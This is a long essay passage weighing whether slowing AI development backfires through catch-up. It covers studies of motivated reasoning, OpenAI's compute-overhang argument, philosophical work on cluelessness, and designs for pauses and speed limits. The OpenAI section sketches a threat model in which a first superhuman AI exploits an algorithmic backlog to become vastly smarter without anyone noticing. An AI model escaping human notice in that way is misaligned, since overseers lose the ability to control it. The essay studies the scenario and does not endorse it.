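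One good answer is that a moratorium needs inspectors and penalties, while speeding up AI needs mainly money. Belrose can therefore oppose a moratorium because of the enforcement it would require, without claiming that the present speed is ideal. She said in the discussion that slowing AI in general was a more reasonable proposal than a moratorium and a bit harder to argue against, though she thought it would also cause some overhang.

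### What is left without an agreed default

The claim that indirect effects are usually smaller than direct ones doesn't depend on which course is the default. It applies equally to Belrose's ten consequences and to Dai's worry about legible problems, and the energy studies support a weak form of it. But it implies only that the total effect of a slowdown will probably have the same sign as the direct effect. Barnett and Grace would both accept that slowing AI down makes it arrive later, but they disagree about whether that is good.

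The complaint about long arguments also still applies. Catch-up can cause a catastrophe only if AI is dangerous, so nobody should be more confident that a slowdown will lead to catastrophe through catch-up than that AI is dangerous. But the claim that more time would make AI safer also adds a step to the case for AI risk, and its supporters have to defend that step.

The rule that an untested argument shouldn't override a robustly good action is harder to defend, since each side will say that its own action is the robustly good one. The rule still works against people who say they would favour slowing AI if it weren't for catch-up. They have already accepted slowing down as the default, so it is fair to ask them for good evidence before they give it up. Many people who make the catch-up argument are in this position, but Belrose isn't, because she thinks misaligned AI is a small risk and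 world government a large one. Calling her argument too clever by half doesn't answer either belief.

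## Are clever people more easily misled by clever arguments?

The phrase "too clever by half" is partly a claim that intelligence can mislead people, because an able person can build a persuasive case for almost anything and then believe it. If that's true, it isn't very reassuring that many able people accept the catch-up argument.

Clever people might be unusually good at defending what they already want to believe, and also unusually easy to talk into things they had no wish to believe. Psychologists have run many experiments on self-serving reasoning, but there is little evidence beyond anecdotes for the second possibility.

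### The skin cream and the gun ban

The best-known experiment on self-serving reasoning is by Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They tested the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning their skill with numbers and their habit of using it. Then they showed each person a table of results from an invented study. For some people the study was a trial of a skin cream. With rounder numbers than the real ones, the table looked like this:

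| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 200 | 100 |
| Didn't use it | 100 | 20 |

The cream did harm, since 67% of the people who used it got better, compared with 83% of those who didn't. But twice as many users got better as got worse, and most of the people who got better had used the cream. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both of these quick ways to read the table would give the wrong answer. Across the whole study, 59% of people got it wrong.

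Other people saw the same numbers in a table showing whether crime had gone up or down in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers varied the column headings at random, so the right answer was sometimes that the ban cut crime and sometimes that it increased crime.

With the skin cream, more numerate people did better whatever their politics, and three quarters of the most numerate tenth got the right answer. With the gun ban, only 57% of the most numerate tenth did. Numeracy helped liberals a lot when the data showed that the ban worked, and conservatives when the data showed that it didn't. It hardly helped anyone when the right answer was unwelcome. In the researchers' statistical model, highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't, compared with 25 points for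 less numerate people.

Kahan and colleagues think that numerate people stopped at the quick answer when they liked it, and did the arithmetic when they didn't. They consider this rational in a way. One voter's opinion about guns has almost no effect on gun policy, but the wrong opinion can cost that voter friends. They also say that it is rare, because few factual questions ever become badges of loyalty to a group. (Whether to slow AI may have become one among the fairly small number of people who argue about it most.)

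The result was less certain than its fame suggests. The 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been quite small.

### When other people tried it

In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), Ballarini and Sloman found that people were biased towards welcome answers, but did not find that numerate people were more biased than others. Numerate people showed bias when they came up with their own answers, but not when they had to weigh competing interpretations of the data. A guest post on Kahan's website, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), disputed that the study was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters argued that a fair test needed a large, representative sample of ordinary Americans.

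Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to address that objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, after one of the original researchers confirmed that it was representative enough. They registered their plan in advance so that they couldn't choose a favorable analysis afterwards. They used the original numbers and added four topics: health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

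People were 9 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics. But numeracy helped just as much when the answer was unwelcome as when it was welcome. On gun control, the original topic, the bias was about 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. That is the reverse of the original pattern, though the difference could have been chance. Only taxes gave a pattern like the original one, and that could have been chance too.

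Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent team, in Australia, that had reproduced the original finding, six that had failed to, and three that had mixed results. Researchers don't always agree on how to score these attempts. Stagnaro and colleagues list a preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues as mixed, while Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, call it unsuccessful, although three of them had worked on it.

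In an experiment with about 1,200 Swedes, Strömbäck and colleagues found that more numerate people were less biased about refugees and crime but more biased about gender quotas and company profits. Time pressure made no difference. The effect of numeracy may therefore depend on the topic, in which case we can't assume that a result about guns applies to AI.

A bias towards welcome answers appears in nearly all of these studies. Being good with numbers generally makes people more accurate, but it doesn't reliably make the bias smaller or larger. So the evidence doesn't support the claim that clever people are especially prone to fool themselves, or the claim that they are exempt.

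Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave people a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms affected support for Islamic extremism. Written instructions for working out the answer reduced ideological bias in their answers only slightly, but putting the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. This suggests that writing out the sums behind the catch-up argument for everyone to see would help more than telling people to think carefully.

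These experiments differ greatly from the AI debate. Anyone can check the right answer to the table in a minute, but nobody knows how much progress would catch up after a pause. Even if the original result had held up consistently, it would only show that clever people defend their own side well, not that elaborate arguments tend to be wrong.

### Refusing to be persuaded

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes. The book seemed obviously correct to him, but so did the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks. Several were about as convincing as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted each other, so he couldn't trust his sense of being convinced. He decided to believe the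 archaeology professors and to ignore arguments against them, even ones he couldn't answer.

His reasoning is sound if false arguments seem as good as true ones. Suppose a surprising claim has a 10% chance of being true. If 90% of such claims that are true come with a convincing argument, but only 30% of the false ones do, then hearing a convincing argument raises the chance to 25%. If 90% of the false ones do too, the chance stays at 10%. Giving the argument no weight is harsher than Karnofsky's discount for rough estimates, which still gives a weak argument a little weight.

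Alexander also has a theory about why clever people might be at particular risk. Most people have lost so many arguments that they have learned not to act on them. Someone who has always held their own in arguments may never have learned this. He suggests this as one reason so many terrorists have been engineers, but he offers no data and mentions another explanation, that engineering teaches people to see things in black and white.

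He uses the rule only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and he admits it has a drawback. People who never learn to ignore arguments are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong. What sounds weird also depends on one's upbringing, and in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work.

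With AI, it is also unclear whom to believe instead. Alexander could defer to archaeologists, who have studied the ancient Near East for generations, but nobody has comparable experience of AI pauses. Following the rule would also have led most people to ignore the danger of AI when they first heard of it. Somebody who was persuaded then by an argument about machines that don't exist yet can't consistently dismiss an argument about overhangs for being speculative.

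### Arguments that fit any conclusion

Another defence is Vitalik Buterin's test of how easily people can abuse a style of argument. In *Galaxy brain resistance* he compares this test to falsifiability in science, and writes that "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing." A listener only has to ask what else the same style of argument would support, whereas Alexander's rule requires knowing which experts to trust.

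The catch-up argument is a case for accepting some of a feared thing now to avoid a worse version later. A government could use the same reasoning to justify starting a small war, and a heavy drinker could use it to justify a few glasses every night. But eighteenth-century doctors also used it to protect people from smallpox, by deliberately giving them what was usually a mild case. This must have sounded perverse to many patients, but it worked. So Buterin's test also has a drawback, since anyone who rejected every argument of an easily abused kind would have rejected inoculation.

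The test works better as a reason to ask for details. Doctors could compare the death rate among inoculated patients with the rate among people who caught smallpox in the ordinary way. Similarly, somebody who makes the catch-up argument can say which kinds of slowdown it doesn't apply to. Christiano's version does quite well here, since it hardly applies to a slowdown in chips. An AI company that relied on his version would have to accept that it gives little reason to oppose that kind of slowdown, which the company might not like.

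### OpenAI and the chips

OpenAI used a form of the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), which says that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to adapt. It adds that many people at the company thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then have a slow takeoff, meaning a slow rise from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. They reasoned that an early AGI would probably face "less of a compute overhang", since the world would have fewer chips for it to use, and that developers might find it easier to coordinate.

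Alexander replied in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), comparing the statement to an oil company's promise to become responsible once climate change turns into a real threat. He pointed out that gradualism doesn't require speed. A company that wanted society to adapt could release a model, wait until researchers had learned what they could from it, and then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November and helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February, and it planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

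He then tried to guess what better argument OpenAI might have had in mind. If researchers do little work now, they may leave easy improvements in algorithms undiscovered. The first AI that is somewhat smarter than people could then find them and become vastly smarter without anyone noticing. If researchers have already found them, the AI would need many more chips to improve that much, and chips are slow to build and hard to hide. This argument is stronger than the version about chips alone, because the dangerous system can use up the backlog itself without anyone lifting a cap first.

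Alexander called this a "galaxy-brained plan", but he also gave reasons for rejecting it. Rivals had matched OpenAI's models within months, so moving fast hadn't given it a lasting lead. The safety researchers he had talked to already had as much work as they could handle on existing systems. One told him that the arguments for going faster had made sense five years earlier, when there was hardly anything to experiment on. And the plan depended on companies behaving far better later than they were at the time.

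A year later the Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted to raise $5 trillion to $7 trillion to build chip factories. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk are playing a game of one-upmanship* (2024), the Journal's sources were unnamed, and the sum dwarfed the whole chip industry. Lovely, in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, asked why someone who worried about a compute overhang would want to increase the supply of compute so much. Many people in AI safety expect more chips to make AGI arrive sooner and the takeoff faster. Another critic thought the plan invalidated OpenAI's entire justification for its strategy.

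Some readers saw this as a sign of gullibility. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety* explained, without endorsing it, a running joke that people in that community are like quokkas, small animals that walk up to strangers because they evolved on an island without predators. On this view, clever people had spent years debating the overhang argument without considering that an AI company might not mean it.

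At least one person defended Altman, arguing in an online discussion that he was making a slow takeoff more likely. The defender cited Christiano's picture of a slow takeoff, in which the world is already spending trillions on AI before the most dangerous systems arrive. If the money has already been spent, nobody can suddenly add it later. The other person in the discussion didn't follow this argument, and pointed out that a post the defender had recommended earlier said more chips would mean a faster takeoff.

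The defence has some merit, because labs might have used the new chips as fast as factories could make them. But the 2023 statement was about the period after the first AGI exists. A lab can then switch chips from other work to the new system, so the total number of chips matters even if none were idle before. Christiano's own guesses also count against the plan, since he thought speeding up chips would bring dangerous AI forward by more than it first appeared.

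The critics seem mostly right that the plan and the statement conflict. Altman could have answered that AGI would arrive before the new factories. An advanced chip factory takes four or five years to build, so a plan made in 2024 would have produced few chips before 2028. But then most of the chips would have come too late to help build AGI, and if AGI took longer, they would have added to the overhang warned about in the statement. The conflict doesn't show that OpenAI was insincere in 2023, when only "many" people there held the view. Altman may not have been one of them, or may have changed his mind.

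### What a convenient conclusion is evidence of

Suppose OpenAI would have published an argument for building AGI soon whether or not the argument was sound. Then its publication isn't evidence for or against the argument's soundness. In the example with the surprising claim, the chance that the claim is true stays at 10%, even though a leading company has endorsed it and stands to gain from it. A convenient conclusion is evidence about how someone chose an argument, and it is a good reason to look for arguments they left out, but it can't show that the argument is false. For example, chips would pile up at the same rate during a pause whether or not Altman ever believed in the overhang.

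People with less to gain have made the argument too. Bostrom and Belrose both warn about overhangs, and neither was defending a company's product. Christiano had left OpenAI by the time he wrote about his work there, though he was defending his own record. The overhang was also part of why nobody in the 2023 debate would defend a plain six-month pause. These examples should count for more than OpenAI's statement, but they are still weak evidence, since these people read each other's work and many have friends at the labs.

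People who want a pause have motives too. Some have built careers on warning about AI, and some run organisations that depend on donors who share their fears. In a group that takes the danger for granted, anyone who doubts that a pause would help may lose friends, which is the pressure Kahan and colleagues describe. A company may want a pause to stop its rivals if it is behind, or to keep its lead if it is ahead.

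Explaining an opinion by its holder's motives therefore does badly on Buterin's test. When Altman wanted more chips, critics could say he was after money and power. When he agreed in September 2026 that the leading labs should slow down, a cynic could say he wanted to protect OpenAI's position. Either explanation may be true, but finding a motive for each opinion doesn't show which opinion is right.

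## What if the indirect effects cannot be estimated at all?

If motives can't settle whether a slowdown would do good, people have to weigh its effects, and some of those may be impossible to estimate. People can discount a rough estimate only if they have some idea how rough it is. Sometimes nobody does, and nobody can say whether the effects are good or bad overall. Philosophers call this *cluelessness*. They have argued about it mostly in connection with charity, though some now use an AI pause as an example.

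### Lenman's bandit

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that everybody is clueless nearly all the time. Shiller quotes his example in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. Around 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit called Richard kills a whole village but on a whim spares a pregnant woman called Angie, who turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

Smaller acts also change who is born. If you delay somebody by a few seconds, they and the people they meet will get home at slightly different times, and some of them will conceive different children. Those children will live different lives and have different children of their own. So the distant effects of almost any act far outweigh the near ones, and nobody knows whether the distant effects are good or bad. Lenman took this as an objection to judging acts by their consequences.

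One reply is that the effects of an act fade over time. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves rejects this because the number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation. She also denies that the good and bad effects will actually cancel out. If 10,000 effects each make the world better or worse by 1, with equal probability, the total will be about 80 away from zero on average, and this average gap grows as more effects are added.

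Shiller defends fading in another way. If some physical events are truly random, they keep reshuffling history, so sparing Angie may hardly have changed the chance that somebody like Hitler would come to power. Similarly, putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck doesn't make you more likely to draw it after a good shuffle.

Greaves's simpler answer is that we should decide by the effects we can foresee. Helping an old woman across the road might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but walking past her could do so just as plausibly. Before the event, the two possibilities deserve equal weight, so neither is a reason to help her or to walk past. Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness and thinks it harmless.

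Her answer relies on the *principle of indifference*, which says that possibilities deserve equal probabilities when the evidence doesn't favour any of them. Lenman rejected the principle, and it causes contradictions when people apply it carelessly. If you know only that somebody will take a book from a shelf, the chance that it is red could be one half (counting red and not red) or one tenth (counting ten colours). Greaves concludes that the principle needs limits, though nobody has worked out exactly what they are. Doctors rely on something like the principle whenever they interpret a trial. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, agrees that practical reasoning can't do without the principle, but doubts that anyone can defend it independently.

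### Why catch-up doesn't cancel

Greaves thinks the real trouble comes from *complex* cluelessness, where people have particular reasons to expect one option's indirect effects to be much better, other reasons to expect them to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Her example is a charity that gives out mosquito nets. The nets save children from malaria. This changes the size of the population, but researchers disagree about whether it grows or shrinks, and about whether a larger population is good. These effects could outweigh the lives saved. The arguments on the two sides concern different things, so there is no reason to expect them to balance.

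Some indirect effects of a pause could go either way, so they cancel. For example, different children would be born with a pause than without one, and nobody has any idea which group would do more good. Someone who calls the catch-up argument too clever by half might want to say the same of all indirect effects.

There is a detailed account of how a pause would leave a backlog of chips and ideas, but no equally plausible account of how continuing at full speed would. The indirect effects that would slow AI further, such as investors taking fright, depend on how markets and legislatures behave, and they could easily be much larger or smaller than the catch-up from that backlog. So the objector can't say that the effects all cancel out.

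Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who has written a series of essays on cluelessness, seems to see the dispute this way. In *From cluelessness to clarity with a different question*, he weighs the extra time for safety research and law against the risks of evasion and catch-up. In *Cluelessness* (2026), he gives a further reason for pessimism, which he calls the unawareness argument. People haven't thought of many of the possible consequences, so they can't give them probabilities.

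*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between the two kinds of cluelessness fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. Complex cluelessness about the total doesn't mean people know nothing about the parts.

### Considerations that reverse a plan

*Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014) defines a *crucial consideration* as one that calls for a major change of direction. For example, a hiker in a forest might carefully work out how much water to carry, then notice that the compass needle has come loose, which makes the planning irrelevant. Several crucial considerations in a row that point in opposite directions form a *deliberation ladder*.

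His main example is whether to fund nanotechnology, and it includes an argument much like the catch-up argument. Nanotechnology could bring new medicines and clean energy, so we should fund it. But it could also produce terrible weapons, so we shouldn't. Somebody will build it anyway, and it would be better for responsible people to build it first, so we should. But responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare, so we shouldn't.

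The next step, from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, is the argument that nobody will prepare seriously until a huge project is under way. The earlier the project starts, the longer it will take, because there is less to build on. On this argument, starting at once gives the most time to prepare. Bostrom then adds two more steps, each of which changes the advice again.

The same thing happens with slowing AI. Suppose again that a slowdown delays AI by a year and that late months are worth double. The value of the slowdown then depends on how much of the year developers later win back:

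| Newest consideration | Share of the year won back | Value in early months |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers get more time | 0 | +12 |
| Stored chips and ideas allow catch-up | 0.8 | −7.2 |
| Lower demand for chips shrinks the backlog | 0.3 | +4.8 |
| Investors leave and progress loses momentum | −0.5 | +24 |

The numbers are invented. The minus sign in the bottom row means that AI falls a further half year behind. Because the table measures only time, this looks like the best result for anyone who fears AI. But AI companies pay many safety researchers out of the same investment. If that money disappeared, much of their work might stop too, and the extra months would be worth far less. A new consideration can therefore show that people have been measuring the wrong thing.

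It is hard to know whether there are still undiscovered considerations that would reverse the answer. Suppose there are three, each with an independent 30% chance of reversing it. Today's answer then has only a 53% chance of matching the final one, including the cases where two reversals cancel out. If each has a 10% chance, the figure is 76%. Bostrom similarly argues that because new considerations keep turning up, a new one should change people's estimates less than first seems warranted. This applies both to the catch-up argument and to the replies to it.

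In 2014 Bostrom guessed that AI and computer hardware should both advance somewhat more slowly than they otherwise would, partly to leave more time for preparation. By 2026 he had a model of the best launch date in which hurrying was better in some scenarios. The two positions aren't strictly inconsistent, because the later model counts only people alive today, but they show how much the advice can depend on what one includes.

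### Going with a best guess

The simplest response is to choose a probability anyway and act on it. Lewis (2023) defends this in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*. On his view, these cases are special because the best guess is fragile, meaning that further investigation could easily change it. This approach keeps ordinary decision theory intact and suggests what to investigate. Lewis would rather study a large effect that is hard to estimate than a small one that is easier, because the large one matters much more to the total. For a slowdown, that might mean spending less effort on chip prices and more on how governments and investors would react.

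But the guess can be nearly arbitrary. Suppose two people have read everything about overhangs, and one guesses that developers would win back 45% of the lost time while the other guesses 55%. If late time is worth double, the first should support the slowdown and the second should oppose it, yet neither could explain why their guess is better. Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that a precise probability badly understates how uncertain people are in such cases.

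### Keeping a range of probabilities

Mogensen explores the alternative of holding a set of probabilities that includes every one the evidence leaves open. Paul Christiano's range for language-model agents can illustrate this, although he wasn't talking about a pause. He put the share of each lost day that is later recovered at between 0 and 0.9, and that range made a day's slowdown worth anything from +1 to −0.8 early days.

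Under the *maximality rule*, one option is better than another only if it comes out better under every probability in the set. Here slowing down comes out better under some probabilities and carrying on under others, so a person may choose either. This differs from a tie, which any small advantage would break. If the slowdown were worth an extra 0.1, the range would run from +1.1 to −0.7, and the rule would still not favor either option.

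Mogensen applies the rule to two charities. One grants wishes to seriously ill children, at about $7,500 a wish. The other gives out mosquito nets and, by GiveWell's estimate, saves a young child's life for about $4,500. He argues that someone who wants only to do the most good need not prefer the nets, because the indirect effects of saving lives are so large and so unclear. He expects much the same of efforts to reduce the risk from AI, since there is no good evidence that they achieve their aim. If he is right, the rule defeats both the catch-up argument against a slowdown and the argument that a slowdown would do good.

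He can't prove that the range of reasonable probabilities is wide enough for this. He relies on intuition and thinks the burden of proof falls on anyone who doesn't share it. He is also inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but says he doesn't know how to defend them without downplaying the uncertainty.

One strange consequence of the maximality rule is that it lets a person turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose the chance of rain could be anything from 20% to 80%. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and costs $10 if it rains, and another pays $15 if it rains and costs $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But the rule allows a person to refuse each bet in turn, because each loses money on average at one end of the range.

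The rule also lets a single extreme probability block a decision. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Magnus Vinding objects that the boundary between plausible and implausible probabilities is vague, so the verdict can depend on exactly where somebody draws it. He suggests judging how strongly the evidence favours an option. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If carrying on is fixed at zero, the slowdown has a midpoint of 0.1 and a half-width of 0.9, so it scores about 0.11, a weak preference for slowing down. If the largest share that developers could win back is 1 instead of 0.9, the score is zero.

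Vinding's essay tied for second place in an August 2026 competition on the Effective Altruism Forum for critiques of cluelessness. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) describes the 76 entries and the judges' comments. One judge, Jesse Clifton, liked the idea of degrees but thought the edges of people's ranges were too fuzzy even for that.

Elliott Thornley's winning essay argued that even a wide range of reasonable views rules out some options. Suppose one view values a slowdown at +1 and a feeble compromise at +0.1, while another values them at −0.8 and −0.1. The compromise isn't the best option on either view. A lottery with an 11% chance of the full slowdown, and otherwise no slowdown, is worth +0.11 on the first view and about −0.09 on the second, so it beats the compromise on both. Clifton found this argument neat but of limited use, because an option can be the best on one reasonable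 view and terrible on another. His example was staying at a relatively responsible AI lab instead of leaving to campaign for a pause. The judges said the competition hadn't significantly changed their minds.

### Bracketing

The third response is to set aside whatever one is clueless about and decide on the rest. This is close to what people who distrust clever arguments already do. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, turn it into a formal rule. They start with a set of probabilities, as Mogensen does, and the version they prefer works like this:

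1. List everyone whom the choice could affect.
2. Take every possible group of these people and ask which option is better for the group in total. If every probability in the set gives the same answer, the group has a clear verdict.
3. Find the groups with a clear verdict that would lose it if anybody else joined.
4. If all these groups favour the same option, choose it. If they disagree, the rule gives no answer.

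In the charity case, the nets are clearly better for the children who might catch malaria and the child who would get a wish, taken as a group. If adding anyone else to the group makes the total unclear, the rule recommends the nets despite the unknown effects on everyone else.

A simpler version would ask about each person separately, drop everyone whose answer is unclear, and add up the rest. But this can recommend something that is certain to do harm overall. Suppose a slowdown is worth 1 to Ann. It also either gains Ben 5 and costs Cara 8, or costs Ben 8 and gains Cara 5, and nobody knows how likely each is. Only Ann's answer is clear, so the simpler version favours the slowdown. But Ben and Cara together lose 3 either way, which leaves the three of them 2 worse off whatever happens. The preferred version notices this because it also looks at Ben and Cara as a group. (Another of the prize-winning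 essays defends the simpler version, on the grounds that moral reasons come from individual people and not from totals.)

### Would bracketing justify ignoring catch-up?

Bracketing leaves out every person whose overall gain or loss can't be judged. It therefore doesn't let someone who makes the "too clever by half" objection do what they would like, which is to count the delay, whose effect seems clear, and ignore the catch-up, whose effect doesn't. For example, a slowdown gives a woman who is 30 today some extra years before dangerous AI arrives, but may then expose her to a more abrupt burst of progress. If nobody can say whether she gains on balance, bracketing leaves her out entirely, so her extra years don't count either.

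The result changes if we apply the rule to places and times instead of people. A slowdown might clearly make the world safer in 2030 but have effects on 2040 that we can't estimate. We would then ignore 2040 and favour the slowdown. Kollin and colleagues consider both ways of counting, and neither works well. It is hard to see why a stretch of time should matter morally, apart from the people living in it. But counting people usually gives no answer, because almost any policy changes who is born. Some happy people will exist only if governments slow AI, and others only if they don't, so it is easy to find groups for whom either course is better. DiGiovanni, who worked on the proposal, prefers to count moments in people's lives, but doubts that the best-justified versions will give much guidance.

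The same deadlock can arise among present-day people. Suppose a slowdown is clearly good for workers whose jobs AI would soon take and clearly bad for patients waiting for a cure. If nobody can say which effect is larger, and the effects on everyone else are unclear, then the effects on the two groups support opposite verdicts and the rule gives no recommendation.

Bracketing can also rank options in a circle. Here is a version of an example from Kollin and colleagues, with AI policies as the options and two equally reasonable views of the later effects:

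| | Pause | Cap on large runs | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value now | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Value later, on the first view | 8 | 0 | 18 |
| Value later, on the second view | 0 | 18 | 8 |

The two views disagree about whether a pause or a cap is better later, so the choice depends on their effects now, and the pause wins. A cap beats no limit for the same reason. But both views agree that no limit is better later than a pause, by 8 or 10, which outweighs the pause's advantage of 2 now. So no limit beats a pause, which beats a cap, which beats no limit. Someone willing to pay a little for each improvement could pay three times and end up with the policy they started with.

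Kollin and colleagues reply that people can avoid this by choosing a whole plan in advance instead of taking each step separately. For a single choice, they suggest a rule that always permits at least one option. In this example it permits all three, so it would not help a government choose an AI policy.

They also lack a full account of how to bracket when people can learn more. Someone who sets catch-up aside because it is unclear may see little reason to fund research that would make it clearer.

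Kollin and colleagues think that bracketing favours charities with near-term benefits over attempts to improve the distant future. Bracketing comes closest to a formal defence of ignoring speculative side effects, but it supports distributing mosquito nets much more clearly than it supports slowing AI.

Greaves ends her paper with some doubt about how much this matters. Decisions about going to war, raising taxes, taking a job or having children all have strong arguments on each side and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people make such decisions somewhat uneasily and arbitrarily, and she thinks being paralysed by every one of them would be close to an illness. Deciding whether to slow AI is the same kind of decision. Continuing at full speed also has effects that nobody can estimate, so cluelessness is no more a reason to reject a slowdown than to reject the alternative.

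## If catch-up is real, should a slowdown be dropped or redesigned?

If AI progress would catch up after one kind of slowdown, that kind may be a bad idea. Rejecting every slowdown would also require showing that the better kinds do too much harm in some other way, or that nobody could bring them about. Similarly, a parent who expects a binge on Saturday doesn't have to give up the weekday ban on sweets. They could buy fewer sweets during the week, or allow only the usual four on Saturday.

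Catch-up could be a reason either to drop a slowdown or to redesign it. A slowdown that leaves little room for catch-up has to cover more people and more kinds of work, so it needs more inspectors and adds to the concentration of power that worries Carlsmith.

### Limiting the inputs

A cap on training runs leaves chip factories working. *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a plan to change the chips themselves, from a working group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at Berkeley. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models. Countries would gradually replace most or all of the existing ones with chips that run approved models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new frontier models, even if stolen. The group thinks this makes a pause of at least a decade feasible, provided that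 world leaders want to pause if others do too.

The calculation behind the 32,000-fold jump gives a rough idea of how much this would help. With the chip factor corrected, potential grows 8-fold from chips, 8-fold from spending and 64-fold from algorithms during a three-year pause. Halting production of training chips would remove the first two factors, since extra money would have nothing new to buy, and leave 64-fold growth, or six doublings. Without a pause, spending would grow 27-fold instead of 8-fold, and potential would grow about 13,800-fold (8 × 27 × 64), or nearly 14 doublings. Measured in doublings, the halt would therefore slow potential to about 44% of its usual speed. That is below the half speed that potential had to exceed in the invented example for a three-year pause to shorten the informative stretch. Stopping all algorithm research while chips and spending continued would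 also leave 64-fold growth, but it would be far harder to enforce.

Better algorithms are the main way around any limit on computing power. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do it in about four and a half. The plausible range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the developer with a tenth of the compute could take anywhere from under a year and a half to almost four years. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly if a pause leaves researchers less compute for experiments, though AI systems that do research could speed up progress.

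He therefore suggests that limits on compute could tighten over time. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, a cap on training runs would have to shrink to an eighth of its original size after two years, and to a 64th after four, to keep capability constant. He thinks such limits could work for a few years, and perhaps much longer, but doubts they could last for decades. Governments could try to catch secret research on algorithms directly, but he finds the surveillance this would take "extremely scary in itself".

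*AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause* offers another way to set the limit, based on how long a skilled team would need to get from what the rules allow to dangerous AI. (In arms control, "breakout time" is how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb.) As chips and ideas accumulate, the breakout time gets shorter, and the limit has to tighten to restore it. This rule would respond directly to the overhang. But it would require an estimate of the breakout time, and people already disagree enormously about how quickly a lab could use a backlog.

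### Lifting the limit in steps

Carlsmith would rather have a regulator approve each new stage of development once developers can show that it is safe enough, with the same controls still in force at the next stage. He thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause after which the race suddenly resumes as before. A participant in the 2023 debate under *AI pause will likely backfire* similarly thought a pause would be useful only if people used it to set up rules that reduce the risk after it ends.

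Lifting a limit gradually doesn't always help, though. Take the two-year pause from the earlier worked example again, with potential growing at full speed. Systems become informative at level 4 and dangerous at level 6, and without a pause researchers get two years between the two. Suppose the government lets progress resume, but limits how fast capability may rise:

| Rule after the pause | Capability reaches 4 | Capability reaches 6 | Informative stretch |
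|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | year 2.5 | year 4 | 1.5 years |
| At most 2 levels a year | year 3 | year 4 | 1 year |
| At most 1 level a year | year 4 | year 6 | 2 years |
| No limit up to level 4, then at most 1 a year | year 2.5 | year 4.5 | 2 years |

The weak limit in the second row is worse than no limit because it spreads out the catch-up burst, so more of it falls in the stretch that matters most. The rule in the bottom row works better because it lets labs use up most of the backlog early and holds them to the old speed only near the danger. That rule needs to last only two years after capability reaches 4, but someone has to detect when it reaches that level.

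Approval in steps has its own problem when several countries take part. A regulator in one country can read a company's secrets and keep them from the company's competitors. But an international body would probably include people from rival governments, so Carlsmith expects the leading country to assume that anything it shows them will leak. Leaks would help any secret projects improve faster, so the slowdown couldn't last as long.

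Carlsmith also mentions sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date, as a way to stop new powers from becoming permanent. But companies that know the expiry date can have their chips ready for it. A government could avoid some of this by letting its powers lapse on a fixed date unless the legislature renews them, while tying approval of new models to safety tests. Companies would still have some reason to stockpile chips in case the powers lapsed.

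### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would slow the frontier without pausing it. One of Amodei's five principles is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei doesn't mention catch-up when he explains the rule.

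In the meantime, Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares this to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

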